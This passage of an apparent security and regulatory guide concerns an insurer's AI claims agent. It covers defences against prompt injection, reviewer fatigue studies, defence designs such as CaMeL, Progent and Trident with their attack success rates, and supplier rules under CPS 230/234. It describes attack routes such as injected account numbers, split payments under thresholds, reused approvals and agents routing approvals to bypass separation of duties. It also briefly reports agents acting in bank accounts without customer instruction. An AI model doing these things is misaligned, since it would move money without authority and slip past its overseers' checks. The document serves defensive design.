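The insurer must decide when the system checks the agent's role or attributes. Saltzer and Schroeder wanted a check on every access, and were sceptical of saving time by reusing earlier results. The Directorate likewise recommends a central "policy decision point" that verifies each request as it arrives. The insurer can use a role to set the agent's maximum permissions, attribute rules to narrow them, and a fresh check before every payment.

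#### When the agent acts for a person

An agent working for someone should have only the rights that both it and that person hold. Suppose a trainee may read household claims but can't pay anyone, while the agent may read all claims and pay up to A$2,000. When the agent works for the trainee, it should only be able to read household claims. If it kept its own rights, she could use it to make payments she isn't allowed to make, which is known as the confused deputy problem. If it took on the full rights of a senior officer who approves A$30,000 claims, one hijacking could cost fifteen times the agent's usual limit.

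The rule is easy to bypass by accident. The claims agent also has its own identity, which it uses for claims that arrive by email. If its software retries a refused request under that identity, the payment the trainee requested goes through. The software should therefore use the delegated token for everything a person asks for, and treat a refusal as final.

### Separating reading from paying

Companies have long practised separation of duties, for example by not letting one employee both approve an invoice and pay it. For agents, the most useful split is between reading text from strangers and moving money. The Directorate suggests defining roles such as "Reader" and "Actuator" (the part that takes action), with clear boundaries between them.

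At the insurer, one agent would read the email and attachments but hold no payments credential. It would fill in a form with the claim number, a type of damage chosen from a list, and an amount. A second program would check the form against the policy and pay the account on file. The form has no field for an account number, so text in an attachment can't supply one. An attacker could still change a A$900 quote to A$1,900, but the money would go to the policyholder's own account. The second program doesn't need AI, and ordinary software would be cheaper and immune to prompt injection.

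Having a second agent approve the first one's payments is a weaker form of separation. The Directorate suggests that several agents approve moderate-stakes actions, and that a person also approve high-stakes ones. But the same text may mislead both agents if they are built on the same model. Jing also cites an industry warning that agents can get around separation of duties by routing approvals through one another.

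Jing built a system with four roles: a planner that drafts actions, a gate that approves or rejects them, an executor that carries out approved ones, and an auditor that reviews the log. On 313 test cases, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 98.3% to 7.7%, and the system refused 11.1% of harmless tasks. Part of the drop came from a sandbox, an operating-system restriction on what a program can access. Without it, 30.8% of attacks succeeded.

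The tests also exposed two mistakes the insurer could easily make. An early version approved the description of an action without checking the file that would run, so an attacker could swap the file after approval. A later version accepted the same approval more than once. A payment approval should therefore name the exact claim, account and amount, and work only once.

### When a person should approve

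APRA expects humans to be involved in high-risk decisions, and the insurer already sends claims above A$2,000 to an officer. The Directorate adds that designers or operators, not the agent, must decide when the agent needs approval.

An attacker can stay under a threshold by splitting a payment. Five payments of A$1,900 on one claim come to A$9,500, but each is under the A$2,000 threshold. *Trident* (2026), which proposes a design for securing agents, points out that any check applied to one action at a time has this weakness. The threshold should apply to the total paid on a claim, and the insurer should set another for the total paid to any one account over, say, 30 days.

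#### How well people review requests

Recent studies suggest that people miss many of the bad requests they are asked to approve. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was arguing for that automated check. Its testers also had no code of their own to lose, so claims officers might do better. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

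People approve fewer unsafe requests from an agent when they have more information about what it is doing. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers made 960 decisions about an agent's requests. In one scenario, a user allows the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file, and nothing in the request shows that the file contains the raw invoices. Volunteers who saw an ordinary prompt approved 55.0% of unsafe requests, compared with 32.5% for those who saw the user's original restriction and a log of the agent's earlier steps. The rate was 24.2% with a display that linked the relevant steps and stated their combined effect, though the difference between 32.5% and 24.2% could be due to chance.

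The fuller displays took longer to read, with a median of 33 seconds for the best one and 16 for the ordinary prompt. At 33 seconds each, an officer would need almost two hours a day to check all 200 claims. She would probably also do worse than the volunteers, who had good reason to stay alert because half of their requests were unsafe. Nearly all the claims in a real queue are honest. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described becoming less careful over time and clicking through familiar prompts.

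Some people stop reviewing an agent's actions altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had approved actions automatically.

Letting people write their own rules in advance doesn't solve this. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people supervise a simulated assistant that sometimes went beyond its task, for example by buying a lounge pass. Those who reviewed each action individually blocked 59.6% of the overreach. Those who first set rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" blocked about 20 percentage points less. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the overreach they were asked about. The comparison is somewhat less reliable because Yan later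 recruited extra people for the rules group alone.

The insurer should settle as much as it can with fixed rules and leave its officers only the few decisions that need attention, such as large claims and unfamiliar accounts. For each of these, the officer's screen should show the original documents, whether the account matches the policy record, and what the insurer has already paid on the claim. Users of Anthropic's coding tool reject only 3% of permission requests but 39% of plans. People probably reject many of those plans as a matter of taste, but the gap suggests that they engage more with a whole decision than with a single step.

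### Designs that enforce limits outside the model

The insurer can write its own rules because claims handling is a narrow job. Researchers have built general designs for agents with more varied work. In these designs, ordinary code checks each action, regardless of what the model has read.

#### CaMeL

Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published CaMeL in 2025. It uses two models, and *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on it, describes how they work together:

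1. A planning model reads the user's request and nothing from outsiders. It writes a short program for the whole task.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When the program needs a fact from an email, a second model reads the email and extracts it. This model can't call tools, and the planning model never receives its output as instructions.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with who may see it.
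5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these labels against the firm's policy and allows or refuses the call.

If the claims agent worked this way, an injected account number would be labelled as coming from the claimant's attachment. A rule allowing payments only to account numbers taken from the insurer's own records would then block the payment, even if the attachment had misled the agent.

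CaMeL has performed well on security, but estimates of its usefulness vary widely. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that it stops nearly all attacks in the AgentDojo simulated workplaces with "comparable task performance", and *ConfGuard* (2026) reports that it completes 77% of tasks. When *Trident* tested it with GPT-4.1, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 42.3% of tasks, compared with 82.5% without a defence.

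The gap grew on ReplanInject, 45 tasks introduced by *Trident* in which the agent usually has to read a document to learn what to do. CaMeL completed 116 of 1,215 runs. In 574 runs its policy blocked a harmless action because the action depended on outside text, and in 377 the second model failed to extract what the program needed. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) predicts that CaMeL will lose less usefulness as models get better at planning and writing code. Better models should reduce the extraction failures, but the refusals would mostly remain because they come from the policy.

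#### Progent

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) keeps a single agent that reads everything, and checks each of its tool calls against a list of rules. Each rule, such as "send messages only to Alice", specifies a tool and the values it may receive. The system blocks any call that no rule allows.

A model writes the first rules from the user's request. After each tool result, it may propose new ones, because the result may show that the agent needs another tool. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, then compares the old and new rules. New rules that only narrow what the agent may do take effect at once, but someone has to approve any that allow more. An injected instruction can therefore lead the model to propose a dangerous rule, but can't put that rule into effect by itself.

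On AgentDojo, Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% with little loss of usefulness, even though every proposed expansion of the agent's permissions was approved in the test. Only 6% of rule changes needed approval, and careful human review reduced the attack success rate to zero.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) makes three criticisms of Progent. Progent checks only tool calls, so it doesn't stop attacks on the text an agent writes. Its guarantee depends on rules that people can easily get wrong. Hostile text in a tool result may also lead the model to loosen those rules. *Trident* shows the damage loosened rules can do. On ReplanInject, 7.0% to 41.8% of attacks on Progent succeeded when the test approved every rule update. Between 5.8% and 11.9% succeeded without any request that would have shown a reviewer the attacker's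 action.

#### Trident and other 2026 designs

*Trident* splits the work among three models. One plans without reading outsiders' text, one reads that text but has no permissions, and one writes the rules using only trusted information. Unlike CaMeL's planner, Trident's can change its plan partway through a task. To do so, it sends the reading model multiple-choice questions, such as which of three suppliers sent an invoice.

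The system counts how many bits of information each answer could reveal. A yes-or-no answer counts as one bit, and a choice among three suppliers counts as log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. If the firm allows *b* bits in total, an attacker who controls the text can steer the agent into at most 2*ᵇ* different courses of action, or four if the limit is two bits. The rules can also count payments to guard against an attacker who splits a large payment into small ones.

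*Trident* compared the designs using GPT-4.1, with these results.

| Design | AgentDojo tasks completed, no attack | AgentDojo attacks that succeeded | ReplanInject tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 82.5% | 34.1% | 20.2% |
| CaMeL | 42.3% | 0.0% | 9.8% |
| Progent | 76.3% | 4.6% | 35.4% |
| Trident | 68.0% | 0.1% | 54.2% |

The attack figures are for a reviewer who approves every request. With that reviewer, 3.4% to 4.8% of attacks on Trident succeeded on the harder ReplanInject tasks, depending on the model. None succeeded when the reviewer rejected every request that showed the attacker's action. Trident made about one request per run. The studies of human review suggest that real reviewers would reject some of the requests that showed the attacker's action, but not all.

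The mathematical limit provided little of the protection, which came mainly from the rules, human approval and hiding the text. A typical ReplanInject run used at least 24 bits, enough for an attacker to choose among almost 17 million courses of action, and the tests set the budgets too high to stop anything. Trident also isn't always the most useful design. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier system called FIDES completed 75.2% of ReplanInject tasks under attack when it could ask for approval, compared with Trident's 64.4%. A Trident run cost US$0.10 to US$0.24, so handling 200 claims a day would cost US$20 to US$48. That is affordable if Trident prevents even one bad payment a month.

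These tests deliberately used older models, because newer ones resist most of the benchmark attacks on their own. *Bounded Agents* (2026) avoids this problem by assuming that the attacker already controls the model. Its test inserts the harmful tool call directly and measures whether the surrounding system stops it. This is a good test for the insurer to copy, because the result won't change when the provider updates the model. In interactive use, the design's limits reduced the share of tasks completed by 8.6 percentage points.

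Limits outside the model can fail too. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues for such limits, but describes agents that were allowed to use a service for downloading software packages and used it to make arbitrary internet requests. The claims agent's email tool creates a similar risk, because the agent could send an attacker anything it can send a claimant. Neither Trident nor Progent would stop an agent from writing a misleading summary.

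Fixed plans can still suit the insurer despite the poor ReplanInject scores. Those tasks are hard because the agent's next steps depend on what a document says, whereas nearly every simple claim follows the same steps: find the policy, check the cover, check the amount, and pay. An engineer can write that sequence once and use a model only to read the documents. Claims that don't fit the sequence can go to an officer.

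### The most the agent could lose

Whichever design the insurer chooses, it can work out the most money the agent could pay out before anyone stops it:

largest loss = hours of misuse × payments per hour × limit per payment

The agent handles 200 claims in an eight-hour day, or 25 an hour, so suppose the payments system accepts no more than 25 payments an hour from it. An attacker would work around the clock, so 30 days of misuse would last 720 hours and allow 18,000 payments of A$2,000, or A$36 million. A stolen token that expires after 15 minutes would allow six payments, or A$12,000.

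Suppose the insurer also caps the agent's total payments at A$50,000 a day.

| Length of misuse | No daily cap | Daily cap of A$50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | A$12,000 | A$12,000 |
| One day | A$1.2 million | A$50,000 |
| 30 days | A$36 million | A$1.5 million |

The cap should rarely disrupt the insurer's work, because the agent normally pays out no more than A$40,000 a day. After a storm, the agent might reach the cap by mid-morning, and officers would have to handle the remaining claims unless two people agreed to raise it.

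The figure of six payments in 15 minutes assumes that the system spaces payments evenly. If it only counts them by the hour, an attacker could make all 25 in the first few minutes and take A$50,000. If the daily cap resets at midnight, an attacker who starts at 11 pm could take A$100,000 in two hours, so a rolling 24-hour total is safer. The payments system must count the payments, since a hijacked agent can't be trusted to do it.

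The sum is an upper limit, not a forecast of the loss. Requiring a separate open claim for each payment would lower it to A$12 million over 30 days, even without a daily cap, based on 200 claims a day at A$2,000 each. A patient attacker would take much less, to avoid notice. One false payment of A$1,850 a day adds up to A$55,500 in 30 days without exceeding the A$2,000 limit or the daily cap.

It also covers only money the agent pays out itself. It leaves out an A$30,000 claim that an officer approves because of the agent's false summary, the cost of investigating and compensating customers, and the harm to honest claimants who wait while an attacker uses up the day's cap.

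The largest omission is leaked data, which payment limits do not reduce. The insurer can estimate this exposure in a similar way. If the policy system allows the agent 100 lookups an hour, 30 days of misuse could expose 72,000 customers' records. If the agent can open only policies with a new claim, and there are 200 of those a day, the figure falls to 6,000.

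## Managing suppliers, and agents that customers bring

The insurer sets the claims agent's payment limits and issues its tokens, but other companies supply much of what the agent runs on. One hosts the model, another wrote the software that calls the tools, and a third sells the weather data that the agent checks storm claims against. Under CPS 234, the insurer must still protect its information assets when a supplier manages them, so it has to know which of these companies manage any of its information assets.

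### Which suppliers manage information assets

APRA doesn't define "manage" in the standard. Corrs' *Managing your information assets the ‘APRA-opriate’ way* reads it broadly enough that a company providing a regulated firm with software, hardware or data, or any related service, has a good chance of being covered. Almost every supplier would meet that test. A narrower one is whether the supplier could read, alter or lose something that belongs to the insurer.

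| Supplier | What it has of the insurer's | Does it manage information assets? |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The text of every claim, plus any copies it keeps | Yes |
| Cloud company behind the model provider | The same text, on its computers | Yes, as a fourth party |
| Maker of the agent's software | Nothing, if the insurer runs the software itself | Only on the broad test |
| Maker of an email add-on | Every email the agent sends | Yes |
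| Weather service | Postcodes and dates | Barely |

The maker of the agent's software is the hardest supplier to classify. It holds no claims data, but a bad update could change what the software does with all four of the agent's credentials. If the maker also hosted the agent, it would hold the standing instructions, memory and credentials, and would probably be the insurer's most sensitive supplier. The insurer could use the broad test to decide which suppliers to question and the narrow test to decide how closely to question them.

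### Four duties under CPS 234

Four paragraphs of CPS 234 deal with assets that a supplier manages. They apply however small the contract is. For the model provider, they would work like this:

- **Paragraph 16.** The insurer must assess the provider's security capability, which means its resources, skills and controls, in proportion to the harm an incident could do. The provider receives medical and bank details, so a short questionnaire wouldn't be enough.
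- **Paragraph 22.** The insurer must evaluate the design of the controls that protect its own assets. It needs to know how the provider keeps one customer's text apart from another's, which of the provider's staff can read it, and when the provider deletes it. A certificate for the provider's head office answers none of this.
- **Paragraph 28.** If the insurer relies on the provider's testing, it must assess whether the type and frequency of those tests are adequate. The factors include how sensitive the assets are and how often they change.
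- **Paragraph 34.** If an incident could do material harm and the insurer's internal auditors want to rely on the provider's own assurance, they must assess that assurance first. They should check which services an audit report covers, for what period, and what exceptions the auditor found.

Paragraph 28 is probably the hardest for a model provider to satisfy. An annual test by an outside firm may suit a data centre that changes slowly, but it is much weaker evidence about a model that the provider has replaced three times since the test.

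CPS 234 doesn't prescribe contract terms, as Corrs points out, but the insurer can't evaluate a control that the provider won't describe, so in practice it needs a contractual right to that information. It also needs someone to read the information, because APRA found boards relying too heavily on vendors' presentations and summaries.

### Material suppliers under CPS 230

The contract terms come from APRA's *CPS 230 Operational Risk Management* (2026), which first took effect on 1 July 2025 with a transition period for existing contracts. *Vanta launches CPS 230 support for Australian firms* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that this period has ended, so the standard now also covers older contracts with material suppliers. *Not so fast* (2026), by the law firm HWL Ebsworth, describes the standard as covering "all contracted service providers" since 1 July 2026. This is correct, but most of the detailed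 duties apply only to material providers.

A supplier is material if the firm relies on it for a critical operation or if it exposes the firm to material operational risk. APRA treats claims processing as a critical operation for every insurer, and providers of claims management and core technology as material, unless the insurer can justify otherwise.

The insurer would find it easier to defend treating its model provider as material, because the provider's model determines what happens to 200 claims a day and a serious fault could send money to the wrong people long before it stopped any work. The insurer could argue that the provider isn't material because claims officers could take over for a day or two. If a firm leaves a supplier of one of the listed services off its register, APRA expects it, under *Prudential Practice Guide CPG 230 Operational Risk Management* (2026), to document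 its reasons, have an accountable executive approve them, and review them every year.

Once the insurer classifies the provider as material, it must do the following:

- Before signing, carry out due diligence and assess the risks from the provider's location and from depending on too few suppliers.
- Have a formal contract that covers, among other things, service levels, data ownership, audit access, liability and termination. The contract must also give APRA access to information and the right to visit.
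- List the provider on a register that goes to APRA every year.
- Notify APRA within 20 business days of entering into or materially changing an agreement that a critical operation relies on.
- Notify APRA before any material offshoring.

Whether an arrangement counts as offshoring depends on where the supplier does the work, so it includes an Australian company that sends claims to computers in Oregon but not a foreign provider that runs its model in Sydney. If a provider normally uses Sydney but diverts requests to Singapore when it is busy, the insurer would be sending medical details overseas without having told APRA. The contract should therefore limit processing to an agreed region.

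The contract must also make the provider responsible for its subcontractors' failures and require it to disclose other important suppliers it relies on. APRA expects a prudent firm to take reasonable steps to list the fourth parties that help deliver a critical operation, which here means at least the cloud company. It also expects firms to manage groups of small suppliers that matter only in combination. The eight tool makers may not be material to the insurer individually, but a fault in any of their tools could mislead the agent, so the insurer could apply one set of checks to all eight.

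All this is a lot of work. Some large institutions have about 150 material suppliers on average, according to GRC Report's *Australian Financial Regulator Warns of Rising Pressures in New System Risk Outlook*. In the consultation on the 2026 changes to CPS 230, one respondent asked APRA to reduce the overlap between the supplier duties in CPS 230 and CPS 234, but APRA made no change.

### How DORA and Part 500 compare

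| | CPS 230 | DORA | Part 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers covered | Material ones, for most duties | All suppliers of ICT services | Those with access to nonpublic information |
| Register | Material suppliers | All contracts for ICT services | No prescribed register of suppliers |
| Contract terms | One required list, for material arrangements | A basic list for all, and a longer one for critical or important functions | Topics for the firm's own policies to address |
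| Regulator's reach over suppliers | Through rights in the firm's contract | Direct oversight of designated suppliers | Through the firm |

DORA, CPS 230 and Part 500 all cover the model provider, but they treat the weather service differently. An insurer under DORA would list the weather service on its register, even if it supported nothing critical. An insurer under CPS 230 could leave it off. Under Part 500, it wouldn't count as a third-party service provider, because postcodes and dates aren't nonpublic information.

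DORA's basic contract terms include where the supplier processes data, how the firm gets its data back, and help during an incident. For critical or important functions, the contract must add precise service targets, rights of access, inspection and audit, and a transition period during which the supplier keeps working while the firm moves elsewhere. CPS 230 requires the firm to be able to exit in an orderly way but lets the firm decide how.

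Part 500 is looser. A firm needs written policies on suppliers, based on its own assessment of their risks, that cover due diligence, minimum security practices and periodic reassessment. The policies must address protections such as access controls, encryption and notice of security events, but the firm may obtain these protections through due diligence, contract terms or both.

In October 2025 the New York State Department of Financial Services published a letter explaining how it expects firms to apply these rules. The letter added no new requirements, but it suggests that firms consider contract terms on a supplier's acceptable use of AI and on whether the supplier may train models on the firm's data. It also advises firms to cut off API connections as well as people's accounts when a supplier relationship ends.

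### Which suppliers regulators oversee directly

In November 2025, EU regulators designated 19 technology companies as critical to the bloc's financial industry, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, according to Reuters' *Amazon, Google named by EU among 'critical' tech providers for finance industry* (2025). OpenAI and Anthropic aren't on the list. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) reports that officials at a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026 indicated that specialist AI developers would probably meet the criteria in future, but gave no timetable. Marc Andries, who leads the oversight, said AI companies had shown interest in joining.

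The UK has a similar scheme. FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) named Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle as the first four companies. In November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). None of the nine is a specialist AI developer. Google and Microsoft also sell access to AI models, but UK oversight covers only specific services that the financial system depends on. A firm shouldn't assume that this includes a model it buys from either company.

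Designation gives regulators powers that no single customer has over a supplier. Under DORA, the lead overseer can demand information, carry out inspections, make recommendations and, in some circumstances, impose penalties. How far these powers extend in practice is less clear. Clancy and Pielichata (2026), in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list*, reported doubts about how much control designation gives regulators over US cloud companies.

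The case for direct oversight is that individual firms can do little about a failure that hits them all. Third parties caused a third of the technology failures in the first annual DORA report (Walker, 2026, *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*). An October 2025 cloud outage affected many financial firms (Morrison Foerster, *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*).

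Australia is further behind. According to GRC Report, APRA is working with other agencies on oversight of critical third parties. In the meantime, it can make a firm classify a supplier as material, which adds to the firm's duties but not the supplier's. Recamara (2026) reported in *APRA warns AI and technology dependencies are reshaping financial system risks* that 80 of the top 100 service providers are offshore, which complicates oversight. In all of these countries, the regulated firm remains responsible for its own suppliers, so an insurer must still carry out all its checks on a designated supplier.

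### Turning APRA's findings into a contract

In its late-2025 review, APRA found that some firms relied heavily on one provider for several AI uses. Few had shown robust contingency plans or tested how they would leave or replace a critical AI provider. APRA also saw limited evidence of contract terms on audit rights, model updates, incident notice or changes in data handling. Where suppliers had built AI into other products, firms often couldn't tell which models or fourth parties those products used.

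APRA gave no counts, but smaller firms have less bargaining power, so their contracts are unlikely to be better.

The insurer could turn each weakness into a term to ask for, and decide in advance what it will do if the provider refuses.

| Weakness | Term to ask for | If the provider refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Audit rights | The insurer, its auditors and APRA may inspect records and premises | Use an independent audit report on the exact service, and seek an exemption from APRA |
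| Model updates | A fixed model version, 60 days' notice before it ends, and notice of changes to filters and fallback models | Run the same test claims every week and compare the results |
| Incident notice | Notice within 24 hours of a suspected breach affecting the insurer's data or keys | Replace keys at the first sign of trouble, without waiting for confirmation |
| Data handling | No training on claims, a fixed region, and deletion after 30 days | Remove names and account numbers before sending text |
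| Hidden suppliers | A list of fourth parties, and notice before it changes | Use the provider's public list, and check it every quarter |
| Exit | Service continues for six months after notice | Keep another way of handling claims ready |

The 24-hour term matters because a thief can keep using stolen keys while a supplier delays reporting the theft. The delay doesn't by itself put the insurer in breach of its 72-hour deadline for telling APRA about a serious incident, because that deadline starts when the insurer becomes aware of the incident.

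#### What large providers accept

Contracts negotiated with model providers are mostly confidential, so outsiders can't say with much confidence what the providers concede. The large cloud companies have offered financial customers special terms for years, which usually include audit and regulator access. The main model providers generally promise not to train on business customers' data by default, and let those customers choose a dated model version. On-site inspections and liability for a model's mistakes are much harder to get. HWL Ebsworth suggests that firms may have accepted substandard AI contracts because they adopted the tools quickly and had little bargaining power.

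Some firms asked APRA to exempt technology and cloud suppliers from the required contract terms because large international companies were hard to negotiate with. APRA's *Final targeted amendments to CPS 230 Operational Risk Management* leaves these suppliers out of the exempt categories, which cover bodies such as central banks and payment systems and are reserved for suppliers with whom no firm can negotiate. APRA accepted that getting better contracts from some types of supplier had taken longer than expected, but said that terms won by large firms tend to spread to the rest of the industry.

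That argument is reasonable for cloud contracts, which banks have had a decade to negotiate. It is weaker for model providers, because the largest Australian firms had few of these terms to pass on when APRA checked.

#### What a small insurer can do

A small insurer can start by asking the provider for the terms it has already given a large bank. The provider won't say what it agreed with the bank, but it may have those terms ready as a standard addendum. The insurer could also buy the same model through a cloud company whose financial terms it has already accepted. It would have to check that those terms cover the model service, and it would depend even more on the cloud company. A third option is to share the cost of an audit with other insurers that use the same provider.

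If the provider still refuses a term that CPS 230 requires, the insurer can ask APRA for an individual exemption. APRA expects exemptions to narrow over time, and an insurer with one would still have to assess the provider's risks and plan for the provider's failure.

If the insurer ran a model with downloadable weights on its own computers, it would be free of the model provider's contract, but it would have to secure and update the model itself. A firm with a small technology team may do this worse than the provider would.

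If none of this works, CPS 230 prohibits the firm from relying on the supplier unless the firm can still meet its prudential obligations in full.

### Depending on one provider

The insurer may depend on a single model without realising it. HWL Ebsworth notes that many AI products are modified versions of a few underlying platforms. If the insurer buys a complaints tool and a fraud detector from two other companies, and both run on the same model as the claims agent, an outage of that model would stop all three. The inventory should show this shared dependence, provided each entry names the underlying model as well as the product.

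APRA requires a credible fallback where AI supports a critical operation such as claims processing. The obvious fallback is to have people do the work, and the insurer can check whether it has enough staff. Suppose each claim takes an officer 20 minutes longer without the agent. At 200 claims a day, that adds about 67 hours of daily work, enough for nine officers working seven and a half hours each. If the insurer can spare only four, they would clear 90 claims a day and the backlog would grow by 110. After two working weeks, 1,100 claimants would be waiting.

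CPS 230 requires the insurer to set the longest disruption to claims processing it would tolerate, and the minimum level of service it would maintain during one. If it has promised to clear claims within a week, it will need more than four officers.

A second model from another provider would cover a longer outage. Every quarter, the insurer could run it on a sample of the previous month's claims and compare its decisions with the main model's. Someone should also check that the two models are different. The insurer would have a second supplier to assess, attackers would have a second set of weaknesses to find, and instructions written for one model may work poorly with the other. A small insurer may do better with officers who can still handle claims by hand, as long as it gives them enough practice.

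### Model updates and shared tokens

A change of model can alter what the agent does while its permissions stay the same. Suppose the standing instructions tell the agent to pass on anything unusual for review. The current model treats a quote with no business number as unusual, but its replacement doesn't. The agent then pays 30 claims a day without review, up from 20, and some of the extra quotes are forged. An access review would find nothing wrong because the insurer hasn't changed a permission, a credential or a line of code.

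Ordinary software updates can also go wrong, but the supplier can usually list what it changed. A model provider can describe test results and general improvements, but it can't say how the new version will interpret the word "unusual" in one insurer's instructions.

Staying on one model version delays the problem only until the provider retires that version, and the provider's safety filters may still change in the meantime. The update also wouldn't normally change the contract, so it is unlikely to trigger a notice to APRA. The insurer therefore has to catch it through its own change process and retest the agent. In *Why Major Banks Are Reining in Agentic AI* (Daly, 2026), Chris Dimitriadis of ISACA, a professional association for technology auditors, recommends reassessing controls after any change to a model, tool connection, prompt or mandate, and scaling the effort to the risk. This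 makes sense for the insurer, which might otherwise spend as much time on a new weather tool as on a new model.

Agents also increase the risk from a supplier that holds tokens for many clients, as Drift did. Suppose a company hosts claims agents for 40 insurers, and each insurer limits its agent's payments to A$50,000 a day. An attacker who broke into the company could take up to A$2 million a day, while each insurer would see only its own loss of up to A$50,000. The attacker would also have good reason to put far more effort into attacking the company than into attacking any one insurer.

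The insurer can reduce this risk by issuing short-lived tokens from its own login server, tied to the supplier's certificate, so that it can cut off the supplier's access without the supplier's help. It should also ask the supplier to encrypt each client's credentials separately and to report the theft of any client's credentials, because a supplier that has lost another insurer's tokens may believe for a week that the rest are safe.

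### Agents that customers bring

Some agents reach a regulated firm without a supplier contract. For example, a customer might give an AI assistant her bank password and ask it to pay her bills. The bank's only contract is with the customer, so it can't audit the assistant's maker or require notice of a model update. It probably doesn't know which model the assistant uses.

A bank may not notice that an agent is acting for a customer. American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* explains that an agent using the customer's phone, internet address and login looks like the customer. At a conference in June 2026, Chris Ward, who runs enterprise payments at the US bank Truist, said he had built working agents in about ten minutes. He doubted that his own bank's systems would distinguish the agents' activity from his.

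#### The restrictions of October 2026

Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* on 22 October that major US banks were finding unauthorised agents inside customers' accounts. In most cases, customers had given the agent permission and shared their login with it, which breaks most banks' rules. Some agents had contacted call centres or seemed to act without instructions from the customer. Morgan Stanley had begun blocking outside agents, and JPMorgan, Bank of America and Citi were restricting them. Daly reports that Wells Fargo has also limited or blocked access.

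A Morgan Stanley spokesperson said that the bank had not observed "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms". This can be consistent with the report, because an agent that logs in with the customer's consent is unauthorised but not rogue. A bank could see many unauthorised agents and no rogue ones, and still decide to block both.

The evidence for rogue agents is thin, because it comes from unnamed sources and doesn't include the number of cases or the amount of money lost. One bank executive told Mills that the bank struggled to tell whether a customer had authorised an agent or the agent had gained access by itself. Banks in that position can't be sure whether rogue agents are common or absent. The stronger reason for the restrictions is that the banks' login systems don't distinguish agents from customers, which they can verify.

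Most of the banks have allowed read-only access or are moving towards it. This lets an agent see account information but not move money, and the banks already allow it for budgeting apps such as Quicken. The restriction works only if the agent uses a separate credential that the bank limits to reading, instead of the customer's password. Even then, anyone who hijacks the agent can see the customer's balances and spending.

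#### The case for letting agents in

A customer may have good reasons to want an agent's help with her own account. *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a paper from the Consumer Bankers Association, a US bank trade group, describes agents that could save people hours of comparing flights or products, and pay bills in the order that suits the customer's finances. People with poor eyesight or little time might benefit most. Bank executives told Mills they recognise customers will want to use agents.

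Banks also have commercial reasons to resist customers' agents. According to the Consumer Bankers Association, agents looking for lower prices may send payments through new systems that avoid card fees. Banks earn money from those fees, so banning the agents on security grounds could also protect that income. The association's concern that the new systems may give customers less protection is fair, but its members would also benefit if payments stayed on cards.

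The law on access to data partly supports customers. Section 1033 of the US Dodd-Frank Act gives consumers a right to their own financial data in electronic form, and the Act defines "consumer" to include an agent or representative acting for an individual. Its drafters were thinking of people and companies, so it is debatable whether the definition covers an AI agent or only the company that runs it. Either way, the right covers only information, not the power to make payments. EU law goes further by requiring banks to accept payment requests from licensed companies that act with the customer's consent.

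The EU approach suggests a better long-term answer than blocking. A bank could give agents separate access, with delegated tokens instead of passwords, limits the customer chooses, and a way to cut off one agent without closing the account. Andrew Shikiar, who heads the FIDO Alliance, an authentication standards body, told Daly that limiting or barring agents is right until they have verifiable credentials that show who they are and what they may do. Blocking is defensible temporarily, but the longer a bank offers no alternative, the more customers will hand over their passwords and hide that they have done so.

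#### Who bears the loss

Suppose a customer asks her agent to pay a US$180 electricity bill, and it sends US$1,800. The law is unclear about who bears the loss.

The US Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 limits what customers lose through unauthorised payments. According to the Consumer Bankers Association, that limit may not apply when a customer has given her card or login to another person, who then makes payments she didn't intend. She might therefore have to cover losses from her AI agent's mistakes. But the association represents banks, which would otherwise pay, and its reading leaves open whether software counts as another person. Card networks voluntarily protect cardholders against unauthorised transactions, but they might not treat a payment by her own agent as unauthorised.

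Some companies set out in their terms who is responsible for an agent's orders. According to American Banker, the US broker Robinhood requires customers to accept "all risk" for their agents' orders. It offers agent accounts with separate funds, spending limits and a button that shuts the agent off. In Australia, the voluntary ePayments Code can make customers liable for losses if they gave their passcode to someone else.

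Responsibility is even harder to assign when an agent is hijacked. If a web page tricks the agent into paying a stranger, the customer did nothing careless beyond using it, and the bank received a valid login. The agent's maker is best placed to prevent the attack, but it has no contract with the bank. Meena Athinathan of the consulting firm Cognizant said that regulators still need to agree on who is responsible, and Ward expects new rules to follow "a new set of accidents".

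A sensible division of liability would make the bank responsible for payments that exceed the limits on its own channel for agents. The customer would bear more of the risk if she gave away her password after a clear warning and when a safer option was available. This would encourage banks to build the channel and customers to use it. Banks would have much less reason to build it if customers bore all the losses, and would be under pressure to block all agents if they had to bear all the losses themselves.

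#### Customers' agents at the insurer

The problem is milder for the insurer, because a claimant's agent needs no login to email a quote for a broken fence. The insurer should treat that email like text from any other stranger. It may receive more such emails, since an agent can keep resubmitting a refused claim, which is another reason to limit resubmissions.

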